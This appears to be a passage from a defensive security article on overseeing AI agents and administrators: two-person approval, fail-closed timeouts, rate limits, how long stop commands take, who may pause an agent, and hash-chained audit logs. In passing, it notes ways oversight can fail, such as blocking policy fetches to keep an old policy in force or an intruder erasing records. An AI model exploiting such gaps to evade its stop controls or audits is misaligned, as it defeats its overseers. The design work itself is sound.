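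This works only if it covers every way of becoming an approver. Intune's approvers belong to a security group. Microsoft says role protection covers changes to which groups hold a role, but doesn't say whether it covers adding a person to a group that already holds one. A company should check that one administrator can't do that alone. Microsoft also recommends administrator roles that expire after a set time and need approval to activate, so that fewer powerful accounts are available to steal. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues more broadly that CISA's advice strengthens administrator access without fully addressing the architecture around it.

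Protecting roles can also lock out legitimate administrators. If they turn on this protection before giving the approver group its role, they need an approval to set up the approvers, so Microsoft advises configuring everything else first. It also tells companies to document an emergency procedure and review every use of it. That procedure bypasses the second approver, so using it should set off an alert that the person using it can't suppress.

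The same protection would suit the rules for AI agents. Anthropic allows any Owner of an organization to change the central Claude Code settings for all its members, and its documentation doesn't mention a second approval. A company can limit the danger by having very few Owners.

### How much safer are two approvers?

Assume that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any one approver in a given year. If the two compromises are independent, the chance of both is

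0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Real approvers are rarely independent, though. They may use the same password manager, have their laptops managed by the same provider, or sign in through the same identity service. If a tenth of compromises hit both people at once, the chance of a shared compromise is 0.001, and each person has a 0.009 chance of a separate one. The chance that the attacker gets both is then about

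0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times higher than the first figure, though still only about a ninth of the risk with a single approver.

Adding a third approver with the same weakness would barely help, because 0.001 + 0.009³ is still about 0.0010. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from what the approvers have in common. At Bybit, for example, every signer relied on the same falsified website. Halving the share of joint compromises would lower the figure for two approvers to about 0.0006, so giving them different equipment would help more than recruiting a third.

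Shared advice can create the same problem. Microsoft offers an AI agent, in public preview, that evaluates approval requests for Windows PowerShell scripts. It may catch things a busy administrator would miss, but if every approver follows its recommendation, one mistake can mislead them all.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs both accounts. An intruder with only one can submit a request and hope that a colleague waves it through. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers approved a clearly dangerous command about 86% of the time. With a second approver that inattentive, the annual risk through one requester's account would be

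0.01 × 0.86 = 0.0086

which is almost as high as with no second approver at all. Administrators probably take more care over wiping laptops than testers do over their fiftieth prompt. Still, the person asking writes the justification, so the approver should treat it as a claim and check it. Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, and Microsoft suggests contacting them directly when a request is urgent. This is inconvenient, but a phone call gives the approver an opportunity to ask why 3,000 laptops need wiping.

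A one-person web shop has no second approver. The owner could approve each change from two accounts on separate devices, which would protect against the theft of one account but not against an attacker who tricks the owner. For a change that can wait, a delay is a reasonable substitute for a second approver. The DNS service could notify the owner of each change by email and text message, then wait 30 minutes before making it so the owner has time to cancel.

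### When no answer arrives

An attacker who controls the channel can withhold messages as well as forge them, so the gate has to be safe when it hears nothing. Documented deadlines differ widely:

| Waiting for an answer | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission prompt or question | None | The action stays on hold |
| Other dialogs forwarded through Remote Control | Five minutes by default | The dialog closes and no action follows |
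| Deletion of a critical folder, at the terminal in auto mode | Two minutes | Claude Code denies it |
| Intune approval request | Three days | The request expires |

All four fail closed, but the consequences differ. A permission prompt that stays open delays the work and can become outdated. Anthropic's other forwarded dialogs, such as a choice of model after a safety refusal, expire so that the session can continue. Three days may suit a planned software change but is a long time for a wipe, because someone may have found the missing laptop by then.

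After three deletion prompts pass the two-minute limit unanswered, Claude Code stops asking and denies further deletions of that kind until the user sends a new message. An unattended agent can then continue with other work, and the user doesn't return to a screen full of old requests.

For the web shop's DNS change, an hour would probably be long enough for an approver whose train is passing through a tunnel. The deadline should cover the whole process, so an unused approval also expires. If the agent still needs the change after an hour, it can make a new request with current information.

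Rules can fail closed as well. If Claude Code can't read a list of deny rules in a central policy, it also doesn't apply the allow rules written beside it. It is less strict when it can't fetch the policy at all, and normally continues with the last copy, or with no server policy if the computer has never received one. An organization can prevent Claude Code from starting in that case, but then nobody can start a session while Anthropic's server is unreachable. This setting doesn't make the hourly update during a session stricter, so someone who blocks the connection can still keep an old policy in force.

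Rate limits reduce the damage when an attacker's commands get through. If a management console allowed ten wipes an hour, an intruder who went unnoticed for three hours could wipe 30 devices instead of thousands. A company replacing all its laptops would need a higher limit for a day, and raising it should require two people. The limit also has to be in a component that the intruder's account can't reconfigure.

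The DNS service could accept one change an hour. Restoring the previous record shouldn't count towards that limit, or an attacker could make a bad change and leave the owner waiting to reverse it.

### How long a stop takes

Refusing new actions doesn't stop an agent that is already working. The time this takes depends on where the stop command goes.

An Owner who turns off Remote Control for a Claude organization might expect every session to disconnect at once. In fact, each session disconnects when it next fetches the organization's policy, about once an hour. If the owner acts at a random moment, the delay for one session averages

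60 / 2 = 30 minutes

and reaches 60 minutes at worst, provided that the fetch succeeds. For a company with 200 agents whose fetches are spread evenly over the hour, about 150 are still connected after 15 minutes. The last one takes almost the full hour. New permission rules from the console reach running sessions on the same hourly schedule. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.286 don't disconnect running sessions in this way at all.

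Removing a device is much faster. With Trusted Devices turned on, it cuts off a stolen phone immediately.

Neither measure necessarily stops the agent. Removing the phone only cuts off the person holding it. After an organization turns off Remote Control, a session started at the terminal keeps running there without the remote connection, but sessions run by a dedicated Remote Control server stop. To be certain the agent stops, someone at the laptop can end the Claude Code process, and the company can revoke the agent's credentials at the DNS provider and other services. Writing these measures down in advance helps, because people under pressure will probably use whichever measure they remember.

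A better design would stop the agent even if the stop command never arrived. The gate could give the agent permission to work for ten minutes at a time and require a renewal from a separate server. To stop the agent, the company would refuse the next renewal. An attacker who blocked the connection would also stop the agent. Either way, it would stop within ten minutes of its last renewal. The disadvantage is that an ordinary network fault would also interrupt the work. Claude Code's dedicated server mode works a little like this, since it exits after about ten minutes without a network, but a session at the terminal continues.

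### Who should be allowed to stop an agent?

There is a good case for letting more people stop an agent than approve its actions. The approver may be asleep when a colleague notices that the web shop is showing strange pages. Remote Control sessions appear only in their owner's account, so the colleague can't stop one from their own phone and would have to get to the laptop or find an administrator. Stopping an agent also takes less knowledge than approving its actions, because the colleague can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct server address.

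The objection is that false stops do harm too. Interrupting an agent while it moves a customer database could leave half the records on each server. A disgruntled employee or a thief with a junior account could stop work repeatedly, and a competitor might pay someone to do this during a holiday sale. People also become reluctant to use a stop button if colleagues blame them for the last false alarm.

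The balance depends on the cost of each mistake. Say that a needless stop costs the shop $50 in lost work, while letting a real attack continue costs $5,000. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above

50 / (50 + 5,000) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. A vague suspicion would be enough. If both mistakes cost the same, as they might for an agent that schedules hospital operations, the threshold rises to 50%, and the decision should go to someone who understands the work.

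For most companies, a good compromise is to let any employee pause the agent for half an hour without asking permission. During the pause, the gate would hold new actions but let a running database transfer finish or return to a safe point. Only an approver could resume the work early, cancel the task or revoke credentials. The gate would also show who had paused the agent and alert an approver if the same account kept pausing it. These restrictions would limit the damage from a malicious pause.

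### Records an attacker can't rewrite

After an attack, the company has to work out what its people really approved. For every action, the gate should therefore record the request it sent, the signed verdict it received, and the action it ran, with the result. The company needs all three to tell whether someone approved an action and what happened afterward.

Signatures protect individual verdicts, but an attacker could still delete entries. To make gaps visible, the gate can include in each entry a hash of the one before. If *h* stands for the hash of an entry and *H* for the hash function, then

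*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes or removes an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. An attacker could recalculate all the later hashes, or cut off the end of the record and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. The company can detect both by regularly saving the latest hash somewhere else. Even emailing it to the shop's accountant every day would do, although this would not protect entries added since the last email.

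Where the company stores the records matters at least as much. The gate should send each entry immediately to a service that lets it add entries but not change or delete them. The agent and the management console should have no other access to that service. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the console could change a rule, exploit the change and then erase the evidence. Auto mode's classifier sensibly blocks the agent from writing to its own session transcripts, but keeping records in a separate account that the agent can't reach protects them better than a model's judgment.

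With complete records, investigators can distinguish between several kinds of failure:

| What the records show | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| An action ran without a verdict | Someone changed the rules or got around the gate |
| The verdict was for a different action | The gate didn't check the binding |
| An unfamiliar device signed the verdict | Someone enrolled a device with a stolen login |
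| Everything matches, but the action was harmful | Someone misled the approver or used their phone |

In the last case, the signature can't prove who held the phone or what the screen showed. If the attacker controlled the gate, even the entry for the executed action may be false. The DNS provider's log is useful here because a different company keeps it. A change that appears there but not in the gate's records means someone had another way to change the DNS records.

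Existing products provide parts of such a record. Intune logs requests and approvals. Anthropic's audit log for central settings identifies the account and device behind each change and refers to the old and new values. Neither log shows every action an agent took on a laptop, so a company has to combine either log with records from the gate or from a proxy that logs the agent's requests.

A vendor's logs can survive an intruder's attempt to hide evidence, as Salesforce's did in the Drift theft. A small organization can copy such logs to a separate account every night. The copies may contain customer data and passwords, so the organization should restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed period.
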